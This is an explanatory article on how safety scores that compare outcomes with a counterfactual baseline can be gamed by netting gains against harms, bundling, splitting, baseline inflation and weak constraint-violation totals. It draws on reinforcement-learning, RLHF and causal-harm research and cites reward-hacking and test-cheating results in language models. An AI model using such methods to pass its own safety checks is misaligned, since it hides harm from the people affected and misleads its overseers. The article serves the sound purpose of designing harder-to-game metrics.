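# Netting and bundling attacks on safety metrics that compare with a counterfactual baseline

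## What netting and bundling do to a safety score

A safety score is a number or a pass-or-fail verdict that rates how much harm an AI system, a product or a company does. Many safety scores rate the difference between what happened and a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the action or product. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a factory has made a river dirtier needs some idea of how dirty the river would have been without the factory.

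Safety scores that compare outcomes with a baseline are vulnerable when good effects can cancel bad ones. A net score subtracts improvements on the baseline from harms. A gross score counts every harm and gives no credit for improvements elsewhere. In a netting attack, someone adds or claims a compensating effect so that a harm disappears from a net score. In a bundling attack, someone presents a harmful component and a beneficial one as a single item, so that the scorer judges only their sum. Neither name is an established term. Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents use a narrower term, "offsetting", for an action that counteracts the effect of an earlier one.

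### The parts of a score

The designer of a comparative score chooses a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, a rule for adding up the deviations, and a unit of account, which is the item being judged.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the baseline from the deviation measure. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. At each step the agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d is the world's deviation from the baseline, and β is the weight on that deviation. The baseline might be the world as the agent found it, as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, or as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action.

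The adding-up rule is part of d. For each thing of value, the designer subtracts its actual level from its baseline level, applies a function f to the difference, and multiplies by a weight, then adds up the results. If f leaves the difference unchanged, gains are negative and cancel losses, so the score is net. If f replaces every gain with zero, only losses count, and the score is gross. If f takes the absolute value, improvements count against the agent as much as damage does. Krakovna and colleagues tested the second and third functions but not the first.

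The term "unit of account" comes from accounting, where the international standards (IFRS) define it as the right or obligation, or group of them, to which accountants apply rules for recognition and measurement. For a safety score, the unit might be a single action, an episode (one run of an agent from start to finish), a software release or a factory. Under the IFRS framework, treating several items as one unit is different from offsetting them against each other. The same distinction separates a bundling attack, which exploits the choice of unit, from a netting attack, which exploits the offsetting.

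### One release, scored several ways

Suppose a developer has built two components. Component A does 8 units of harm and component B does 10 units of good, both measured against a world with no release. A release passes if its net effect is not negative.

| What the developer submits | Net effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −8 | fails |
| A and B together | +2 | passes |
| B alone | +10 | passes |

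The +2 is accurate, since people are 2 units better off than they would be with no release. But they are also 8 units worse off than they would be with B alone, and the score doesn't include that loss because the scorer never compared the bundle with B alone. A developer who has B can therefore add up to 10 units of harm to the same release and still pass.

Netting does not require a joint release. The developer could submit A by itself and claim credit for B, which it shipped last year. The validity of that claim depends on additionality, the requirement that a credited improvement would not have happened without the credit. Additionality is also a central issue with carbon credits. If B would have happened anyway, its 10 units belong in the baseline, and the effect of the submission is −8.

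The example has so far treated all units as alike. If A leaks private data and B prevents wrong medical answers, the scorer needs an exchange rate, the amount of one good effect that cancels one unit of a given harm. At one for one, the bundle still scores +2. If each unit of leaked data counts one and a half times, the harm comes to 12 and the bundle fails at −2. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about tests of when a model refuses a request, where merging needless refusals and missed dangers into one number sets a weight for each error. The mix of test items matters too, since a permissive model scores better when most requests are safe and a cautious model scores better when most are unsafe.

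Designers sometimes set the exchange rate without thinking about it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an imagined chemical plant whose AI controller is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. A kilogram of oxygen and a kilogram of poison then carry the same penalty, so the controller should prefer a reaction with a small amount of toxic waste to one with a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty does not help, and a high enough penalty stops the plant.

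Current evaluations of AI agents contain exchange rates of this kind. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for autonomous agents, combines outcome safety, awareness and task utility into one weighted total, so on tasks where all three apply, an agent can make up some lost safety with usefulness. This offset is limited because outcome safety has the dominant weight, and has all the weight on tasks where the danger arises from how the agent does the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) excludes safety from its overall average. These scoring rules are not evidence that anyone has gamed the scores.

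A's harm and B's benefit may also fall on different people. If one group loses 8 units and another gains 10, the total is still +2. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy which maximises the expected outcome can leave individuals worse off than they would otherwise have been. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of cooperation between language-model agents, reports that agents often did favours for one team at the expense of an absent team. Among the favours that the experimenters classed as traps, 43.9% harmed the absent team. With an explicit penalty for that harm, the figure fell to 24.1%, but the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. These agents were not trying to improve a safety score, so the result shows only that the same act can easily help one party and harm another.

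Netting across time requires only a late measurement. If A does its 8 units of harm in January and B delivers its 10 units of good in June, an end-state score, computed only from the state of the world at measurement, is +2 in December. An action-record score, computed from everything the agent did, including what it later reversed, still includes the 8 units of harm. The agent can also undo its own earlier work before the measurement, as when a simulated agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back.

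Baseline inflation doesn't require B. The developer makes the counterfactual look worse than it is, so the scored action looks better. If the developer persuades the scorer that people would have lost 8 units even without the release, A alone scores zero and passes.

Firms have done this for money, though in electricity markets rather than in AI. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a settlement between the US federal energy regulator and the Rumford Paper Company, describes one case. Rumford's mill in Maine normally drew about 95 megawatts, nearly all of it from a generator on the site. In 2007 the company joined a programme that paid electricity users to cut their consumption below a measured baseline. While the grid operator was measuring that baseline, Rumford turned its generator down, by 30 to 40 megawatts according to the regulator's investigators, and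 bought replacement power for about $120,000. It then ran the mill as usual again and claimed the difference as a reduction. The baseline stayed frozen as long as the operator accepted Rumford's offer each day, so the company could repeat the claim for six months. It collected $2.8 million for cuts it never made. Rumford admitted the facts in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud.

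Splitting is the reverse of bundling. Suppose the rule limits harm to 5 units per step instead of looking at the net effect. A does 8 units of harm and fails as a single step, but the developer can divide it into two steps of 4 that both pass, and the total harm is the same. This works only if the harm is divisible and nobody keeps a running total. Accountants face both problems with contracts, and under the IFRS framework they should look at a contract's substance. They may need to treat two contracts as a single unit if the same parties signed them at the same time and one merely nullifies the other. They may also need to account separately for each set of rights in a single contract if those sets could have come from separate contracts.

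### Agents that learn it and developers who choose it

An agent in training may learn to exploit a score because doing so increases its reward, without anyone having planned it. A developer may also read the rule, notice a loophole and use it deliberately.

Recent experiments document the first route for reward gaming in general. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on small grid puzzles, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers actually wanted. In one puzzle, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it gets visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step on and off a single tile. For the two larger model sizes, the visible reward settled at about +22 while the hidden score ended near zero, out of a maximum of around 50. The same models had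 scored near the floor before training and showed no such gap, so training produced it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration, because the models found a nearby reward at once and never tried a full lap.

The effect of training depends on what it rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared two kinds of training on coding tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. After training that rewarded cheating, one model cheated on 52% of tasks and a second on 13%. After ordinary coding training, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. On another test, however, ordinary training raised the first model's rate of cheating from 23% to 30%.

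The experiments support the general claim that an agent can learn to exploit loopholes in its reward, but none of them shows a netting attack. The Boat Race agent hides no harm behind a benefit, and a score that subtracted backward steps from forward ones would have given its loop roughly zero. Whether agents learn to net harms in particular is a separate empirical question.

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the developer's route with an online platform that knows the auditor's rule before it acts. The auditor runs a classifier over the content that the platform recommends and passes the platform if the average harm score is low enough. The platform can paraphrase a harmful post, or give a video another caption, whenever the new version means the same and scores lower. In one of the paper's invented catalogues, the pass mark is 0.20 and a reworded harmful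 item scores 0.10, so a platform could recommend only that item and still pass. Burnat and Davidson prove that this gap between score and harm exists for any score that rates equivalent harmful versions differently. They test it on synthetic data and do not report a platform doing it.

Rumford did choose its baseline deliberately, though its senior managers repeatedly questioned whether the plan was legitimate. They went ahead after the outside consultant who designed it told them it was. An inquiry into a company can depend on records of such doubts and assurances. For a trained agent, the reward it received and how its behaviour changed during training are more useful evidence.

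### Why anyone uses net scores

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to let benefits cancel harms and to compare with a baseline.

The baseline keeps a scorer from blaming an actor for harm that the actor did not cause. In an online discussion, Krakovna said its role was to "filter out effects that were not caused by the agent". *Counterfactual harm* (2022) shows what goes wrong without a baseline, using the example of an AI assistant that manages an investment for a client, Alice. An assistant that is only risk-averse will shrink or cancel her investment, and it never picks an available option that always increases her return. Its objective cannot separate losses that the assistant causes from losses that would have occurred anyway. An assistant that penalises only the harm it adds relative to the default never lowers her expected return.

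Net scores also permit trade-offs, which a flat ban on irreversible changes does not. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. The ban would stop it from breaking the eggs, regardless of how valuable the omelette was. Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on all change also discourages unexpected benefits, such as an agent finding a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing something else.

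The third reason is that an agent needs an incentive to repair its side effects. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and an open door lets in wind that will knock over a vase. If the scorer penalizes the agent for the full expected damage when it opens the door, and doesn't reduce the penalty when it closes the door, the agent has no reason to close it. But undoing effects is not always good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) distinguishes between effects that were only a means to the end, like the open door, which an agent should reverse, and effects it was sent to bring about, which it should leave alone.

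None of these reasons applies to the release with A and B. The developer caused the 8 units of harm, B repairs none of it, and B works without A, so getting B's benefit did not require accepting the harm. If B could not run without A, the developer could only choose between a release worth +2 and no release, and it would be correct to pass the bundle on its net score.

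## The mathematics of scores that let gains cancel losses

Let d be the loss in one component of a score, so that an improvement on the baseline makes d negative. The simplest net score is a weighted sum of these losses:

S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

A lower S is better, and a release passes if S is zero or less. Designers usually choose the weights to express each component's importance, but the ratio of two weights is also an exchange rate, which stays the same however large the harm becomes. If component 1 worsens by one unit, S rises by w₁, and an improvement of w₁/w₂ units in component 2 cancels the rise.

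Someone who only wants to pass will therefore buy the cheapest compensating effect. In the earlier example, 8 units of leaked data at a weight of 1.5 bring S to 12. The table gives invented prices for bringing S back to zero.

| Improvement | Weight per unit | Price per unit | Price of 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer leaks | 1.5 | $3.00 | $24 |
| Fewer wrong medical answers | 1.0 | $1.00 | $12 |
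| Less unclear wording | 0.2 | $0.10 | $6 |

The developer will improve the wording and fix none of the leaks. The choice depends on the cost of improving each component divided by its weight in the score, so improving a trivial component can cancel a serious harm if the improvement is cheap enough.

A heavier weight on the critical dimension reduces the problem but can't remove it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this for any weighted average of quality scores between 0 and 1. If system A scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on every other, its average is 1 − w, where w is the critical weight. If system B has the same score on every dimension, somewhere between 0 and 1 − w, then A has the higher average although B is better on the critical dimension. Even with a critical weight of 0.9, a system that scores 0 on safety and 1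 on everything else averages 0.1 and beats one that scores 0.05 throughout.

But both systems in that example are terrible. With a weight of 0.9 on safety, the other dimensions can make up for a safety gap of at most (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or about 0.11. With a weight of 0.5, they can make up for any gap short of the full scale. The paper allows composite scores for ranking systems that have already met a safety requirement, but not for deciding whether they meet it.

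Other kinds of average make compensation harder or rule it out. A system that scores 0.2 for safety and 1 for usefulness has an arithmetic mean of 0.6, the same as a system that scores 0.6 on both. Its geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.45, and no usefulness score within the scale could raise that to 0.6. Its minimum is 0.2, and no gain in usefulness can raise it. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of such formulas, calls the arithmetic mean fully compensatory and the minimum non-compensatory. The geometric mean lies between them, because a strength can offset a deficit, but each further loss takes a larger gain to offset. The size of that gain also depends on how the designer scaled the components.

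### Signed, truncated and absolute sums

A designer can also keep the plain sum and choose among the three functions introduced earlier. If a release causes total losses L and total gains G, the signed sum is L − G. The truncated sum, which adds up max(d, 0), is L, and the absolute sum is L + G.

The differences show up when a developer has several options. In the next table, all weights are 1 and the component columns show each loss d, so negative numbers are improvements.

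| Option | Leaks | Wrong answers | Unclear wording | Signed | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gains only | 0 | −4 | −3 | −7 | 0 | 7 |
| Harm and gains | 6 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 6 | 13 |

On the signed score, the release with harm and gains passes and scores better than no release. On the truncated score, it does as badly as the harm alone, so adding gains doesn't improve the result. But gains alone also score the same as no release, so the developer needs some other reason to produce them. The absolute score is the strangest measure of harm here because it rates the purely beneficial release worse than the purely harmful one. It makes more sense as a measure of interference.

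Truncation stops gains from cancelling losses, but an agent can still trade one loss for another at a rate set by their weights. If it removes the 6 units of leaks and causes 6 units of wrong answers instead, the truncated score is still 6. With unequal weights, the agent would score better by moving the harm to the component with the lowest weight.

Truncation also prevents cancellation only at the level where the scorer applies it. The 6 units of leaks might consist of 10 new units in one product and 4 fewer in another. If the scorer truncates each product separately, the loss is 10. Because max(x + y, 0) is never larger than max(x, 0) + max(y, 0), dividing a total more finely can raise a truncated score but never lower it. A designer who wants to prevent cancellation therefore has to decide which totals to divide, including totals over time and over people.

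### Violations that average out over time

Researchers who study safety limits for learning agents often use a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by taking actions. Each action earns a reward, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The constrained version adds a cost to every action and a limit on the expected total cost of an episode. The agent has to find the policy that earns the most reward within the limit.

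During learning, the agent doesn't know the rewards, costs or probabilities, and it may try a different policy in each episode. Let cₖ be the expected cost of its policy in episode k, and let b be the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, defined two ways of totalling the violations over K episodes, which later papers call weak and strong:

weak violation = (c₁ − b) + (c₂ − b) + … + (c_K − b)

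strong violation = max(c₁ − b, 0) + max(c₂ − b, 0) + … + max(c_K − b, 0)

They defined regret, the reward that the agent misses compared with the best policy that respects the limit, in the same two ways. Weak regret also allows cancellation, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best safe policy, and this surplus offsets episodes with poor rewards.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the episode costs alternate between 6 and 4, so the deviations alternate between +1 and −1. After 1,000 episodes, the weak violation is zero and the strong violation is 500. The weak violation never rises above 1, however long the agent continues, while the strong violation grows by an average of half a unit per episode. If the reward is one unit above that of the best safe policy in the unsafe episodes and one unit below it in the others, weak regret after 1,000 episodes is also zero, even though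 the agent broke the limit in half of them.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four learning algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program in every episode, which is slow. Efroni and colleagues proved that the strong regret and strong violation of these two grow no faster than √K, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The other two are Lagrangian methods, which penalise cost and adjust the size of the penalty as the agent learns. They need less computation, and many practical algorithms for safe learning work this way. But Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak totals for these methods, and weak totals allow what they called "error cancellations". They left open whether anyone could prove more.

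The cancellation arises from how the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) is updated. After each episode it changes in proportion to cₖ − b, rising if the agent exceeded the limit and falling if it stayed below. A run of cautious episodes lowers the weight, so the agent takes more risks until violations raise it again. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues attribute the cancellations to these oscillations rather than to a weakness in the earlier proofs. Their algorithm damps the oscillations by shrinking the weight slightly in each episode and giving the policy a bonus for staying random. They proved that its strong regret and strong violation grow no faster than K to the power 0.93, which answered the open question. Some of the same researchers had already removed cancellation from a related Lagrangian method, with a √K bound, in *Cancellation-Free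 Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), but that algorithm required much more computation.

A bound of V on strong violation permits at most V/ε episodes that exceed the limit by ε or more, because each adds at least ε to the total. With ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the K^0.93 bound permits about 380,000 such episodes in a million, while a √K bound permits 1,000. The 2024 proof therefore guarantees that violations eventually become rare, but on its own it offers little protection over any realistic period.

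Müller and colleagues also ran simulations in a small random environment with five states, five actions and one constraint. The older price-based algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, while the damped version settled down. The older algorithm nevertheless scored better on weak regret. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The damped algorithm did better than its bound suggests, using settings that the researchers chose by experiment rather than from the proof. They made the reward conflict with the constraint because otherwise the agent could easily satisfy the constraint and would not oscillate. The simulations show that a standard algorithm can net its violations without anyone intending it to, but not how often real tasks contain such a conflict.

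Newer algorithms reduce or eliminate the memory that lets an agent offset violations with past good behaviour. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, achieved the √K rate with an efficient algorithm whose penalty weight takes only two values: zero when the current policy appears to meet the limit, and high when it doesn't. Past caution therefore doesn't reduce the penalty. They note that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by being overly safe in later episodes.

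*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. Earlier researchers also used margins, but their proofs let the sum of the margins offset the sum of the violations, which is netting again. This paper instead makes the margin large enough at each stage to cover the errors expected at that stage. Total strong violation then stays nearly constant however long the agent learns. In exchange, the bound on strong regret grows as K to the power 5/6, faster than √K.

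*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) obtains √K bounds on both regret and strong violation, even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes and the number of states is very large. The paper compares seven results from 2026, and three of them, including the result for one of its own two algorithms, still bound only the weak violation.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives the most direct comparison on realistic control problems. Its learner sees the conditions before each episode and picks a controller from a fixed set. One simulation has six controllers for a drone, which may overshoot its target height by at most 1.75 centimetres on average. Another has eight thermostat schedules for a building, with a limit on discomfort. The new algorithm recomputes the penalty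 weight on overshoot or discomfort each round from its current estimates. Its strong violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two methods that accumulate signed deviations. On the drone its regret was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88 for the other two methods.

Some of that difference comes from early training rather than cancellation. The older methods start with a penalty weight of zero and break the limit while they learn to raise it. On the drone, this early phase lasted about 10,000 episodes and produced more than half of their violation. Afterwards, their policies still crossed the limit more often than the new algorithm's, about four times as often on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

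Zero strong violation still allows some netting, because cₖ is itself an average. A policy with a cost of 0 in half its runs and 10 in the other half has an expected cost of 5, so it complies with a limit of 5. The strong measure prevents one episode's policy from offsetting another's, but it still lets low-cost runs offset high-cost runs of the same policy. Pandit and colleagues' main version also averages over conditions, so a drone controller could exceed the limit with heavy loads and still comply by staying far enough below it with light ones. They prove similar bounds for a stricter version that applies the limit under every condition, provided that some safe choice is always available.

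Training methods for language models use averages of this kind. Safe RLHF, which learns from people's judgements, trains one model to predict how helpful an answer is and another to predict its safety cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes how the method then maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected cost over all prompts and answers below a threshold. A very safe answer to one prompt can therefore offset an unsafe answer to another. Later methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

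*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation" and replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). In the last steps of training, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under the truncated rule. Cancellation would produce that pattern, but so would training that had not yet brought the average cost within its limit. None of this work shows a deployed system exploiting the gap. The simulated agents followed price rules that happened to produce alternating behaviour, and none of them behaved well in order to offset a violation.

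### Harms that average out across people

An average over people can hide harm in the same way. Suppose 70% of patients survive in both the treated and untreated arms of a drug trial. The average effect is zero, but the drug may have killed some patients and saved as many others. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studies the fraction of people who would have a good outcome without a treatment and a bad outcome with it. Nobody can measure this fraction directly, because each patient either gets the drug or does not.

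The trial does put limits on it. Divide the patients by what would happen to them in each case. Let a be the fraction who survive either way, s the fraction who survive only with the drug, and h the fraction who survive only without it. The rest die either way. Survival in the untreated arm is then p₀ = a + h, and survival in the treated arm is p₁ = a + s. Subtracting one from the other gives the average effect:

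p₁ − p₀ = s − h

This is a net score, in which every patient saved cancels one patient killed. The trial reveals p₀ and p₁ but not a, so it cannot separate s from h. Everyone in h survives without the drug, so h is at most p₀. Everyone in h dies with the drug, so h is also at most 1 − p₁. And since s cannot be negative, h is at least p₀ − p₁. Together these facts give

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

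If 70% of patients survive in both arms, h can be anywhere from 0 to 30%. The next table shows both extremes for 100 patients.

| What the drug does | Survive either way | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| As much good and harm as possible | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In either case, 70 of the 100 would survive with the drug and 70 without it. A larger trial would measure the two survival rates more precisely but would not narrow the range. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with deriving these bounds for randomised trials in 2004.

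Kallus extends the bounds to use background information about each person. Suppose the patients fall into two equal groups. In the younger group, everyone survives without the drug and 90% survive with it. In the older group, 40% survive without it and 50% survive with it. Overall survival is still 70% in both arms. But every death among the treated younger patients must be due to the drug, so the harmed fraction in that group is exactly 10%. In the older group it lies between 0 and 40%. Averaging over the groups gives a range of 5% to 25%, so the trial now proves that the drug kills some people, even though its average effect is zero.

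Kallus found something similar when reanalysing a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Participants received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one, and the outcome was whether they found a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling would have had a slightly positive average effect. Without background information, the lower bound on the fraction harmed by the switch was zero. With it, the lower bound was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have been worse off, though the method does not identify them.

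A high upper bound is not evidence of harm. In the drug example, the trial does not rule out a harm rate of 30%, but the true rate could be zero. Further assumptions about how outcomes with and without the treatment are related can give a single estimate, but *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* warns that no data can test such assumptions. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) proposes rules for assigning treatments that limit the harm rate, using the bounds where the rate is unknown. The French analysis shows that a favourable average can coexist with harm to some people. It does not show that anyone designed the counselling programmes, or chose how to evaluate them, to hide that harm.

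Counting people separately still nets the effects within each person. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate cause, such as a drug's toxicity. In the paper's invented example, half the population is well without the treatment. The direct effect would make them ill, but the indirect effect cancels it. The other half is ill without the treatment. The direct effect would cure them, but the indirect effect cancels that too. Everyone ends up as they would have been without the treatment, so the fraction harmed overall is zero, even though the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half. Whether these effects count as harms depends on how one defines harm.

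## Arguments over when a benefit cancels a harm

The formulas in the last section show how a gain can hide a loss, but not when a scorer should allow this. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether someone who gains as much as they lose has been harmed, and whether one person's gain makes up for another's equal loss. They have mostly tested definitions on invented cases. Such arguments can't show that anyone has gamed a score, but they can help a designer decide which gains to count against which losses.

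### Comparing with a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson start from the common view that an action harms a person who would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they have the scorer name a default action for the comparison, such as giving no treatment. Let U be how well off the person is after the action, and U₀ how well off the same person would have been after the default. Then:

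expected harm = average of max(U₀ − U, 0)

expected benefit = average of max(U − U₀, 0)

Both formulas are truncated, so one action can have both a harm and a benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm is the change in average welfare, a net score like the average effect in the earlier drug trial.

Suppose a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of the people it kills would have recovered untreated. It also benefits 40% of patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1, so the extra 10% who benefit cancel out the 10% who are harmed.

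To prevent that cancellation, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. An agent that maximises the result accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, and treatment 2 scores lower than that only if λ is above 3.

A scorer might try to get the same result without counterfactuals by penalising a death under treatment 2 more than a death under treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no such fixed penalty works in every environment. Under mild conditions, for any objective based only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the environment can change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if it does more harm than an available alternative without having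 a higher expected utility.

Harm can be reduced without losing much benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their measure of harm to a model, fitted to clinical trial data, of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that most improved symptoms, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%.

### Falling below a default level

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. By its definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and taking that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

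Beckers and colleagues also use a broader test of causation than whether the outcome would have been different without the action. That simple test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so by the simple test the heart attack did not harm him. The broader test lets the scorer hold some facts fixed. If the scorer holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. The same reasoning undermines a common defence of harmful acts, that somebody else would have done the same damage a moment later.

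The default level depends on what people can reasonably expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in America, where waiters expect tips, but not in a country without that custom. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers measure harm as the shortfall from the default or from the best outcome the diner could have brought about, whichever is lower. If the usual tip is $20 but the diner has only $5, giving all $5 does no harm and giving $1 does $4 of harm.

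The two definitions give different figures for the treatments.

| For every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 80 | 80 |
| Extra survivors compared with no treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Harmed, by the definition of Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues count all 20 people whom treatment 2 kills as harmed, including the 10 whom the disease would otherwise have killed, for the same reason that the heart attack harmed Batman. Treatment 1 also leaves 20 people to die. If the effects of the two treatments are independent, treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them. Beckers and colleagues treat being cured as the default, and a better option was available, so they count these 16 as harmed too.

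One objection is that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Under a rule that only minimised harm, no treatment would then rank above treatment 2, even though treatment 2 saves 30 more people in every hundred. The objection is weaker against the rule Richens and colleagues propose, which weighs harm against benefit and rules out treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. They also let the default vary with the question. If guidelines require treatment 1, the default for a doctor who does nothing is treatment 1, while the default for a passing bystander is doing nothing.

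Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default, and both regard this flexibility as an advantage. The flexibility is less of an advantage when the party being judged chooses the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The manufacturer can argue that the car prevented something worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both crashes. The manufacturer's argument succeeds if it leaves that option out of the model.

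Richens and colleagues give their own counterexamples, one of which is very close to netting. Alice steals money from Bob, and Bob's colleague Eve feels sorry for him and gives him the same amount. If the default level is what Bob had at the start, he isn't below it, so by the rival definition Alice did not harm him. Raising the default by the amount stolen would fix this, but then the default would depend on the size of the theft.

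The basic formula of Richens and colleagues has the same problem, because without the theft Eve would have given Bob nothing. To get the answer they want, they count only the theft's direct effect and hold Eve's gift fixed. Beckers and colleagues had already objected that a scorer who can choose which causal paths to count can tailor the result. The objection and the counterexample are both fair. Each definition lets a gift cancel a theft unless the scorer deliberately separates the two.

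### The case that a good offset does no harm

Philosophers have discussed the same problem with greenhouse gases, and John Broome makes the strongest case that offsetting can avoid harm altogether. Climate damage depends on the total concentration of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, not on who emitted it. Someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and prevents the emission of another tonne leaves the concentration unchanged. Nobody faces a hotter climate because of that person, so there is no victim to compensate. Broome concludes that "you do no harm" (quoted in Deigan 2021, *Offsetting Harm*). William MacAskill makes the same point by contrasting offsets with medieval indulgences. An adulterer who buys an indulgence does nothing for the person they betrayed, whereas an effective carbon offset prevents the harm.

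Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects both premises of this kind of argument: that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and that the net result is all that matters morally. The objection to the first premise is partly about timing. Deigan points out that trees usually decompose when they die and return their carbon to the air. If a young forest takes decades to absorb the carbon from one flight, the concentration is higher in the meantime, and the people who suffer from the extra warming may not live to benefit later. Whether real projects deliver even the promised reduction is a separate question.

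Deigan's own objection applies even if the net result is the same. He imagines a machine that is about to zap an innocent person. The zap will hurt more the more weight there is on a scale, which now holds seven pounds. A bystander who would rather have a blue one-pound weight than a red one adds a red one to the scale and removes a blue one. The zap hurts no more than before, and Deigan thinks the swap is permissible. But the zap would hurt less without the red weight, so he concludes that adding it did harm, and that removing the blue weight offset this harm without preventing it. By contrast, someone who unloads a gun before pulling the trigger prevents their own act from doing harm. Broome himself accepts that the molecules a person emits will still do damage after that person has offset them.

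Deigan rejects the claim that offsetting does no harm, but still thinks offsetting can be permissible. The usual justifications for harming people don't explain why the swap is permissible. A surgeon may cut a patient because the operation requires it and does the patient much more good than harm, but the swap does the victim no good at all. Deigan therefore proposes a new rule that a person's net contribution to any aspect of a harm must not be positive.

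This rule permits netting only if both changes affect the same harm and happen before it occurs. A person who stops someone else's zap and then gives the victim an identical one breaks the rule, because the second zap is a new harm. If one scale controlled the strength of the zap and another its length, the bystander could not make it weaker but longer without the victim's consent. The rule therefore provides no way to weigh one aspect of a harm against another.

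Deigan admits that he can't fully explain why replacing one zap with an identical one is worse than swapping two weights, since the victim ends up the same in both cases. He finds harm in the swap by judging the added weight separately, but his rule requires judging everything the bystander does together. He and Broome disagree less than it seems, because they differ largely over whether to judge the bystander's actions separately or together, and they agree that the swap itself could be permissible.

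### Offsetting a risk by stopping someone else

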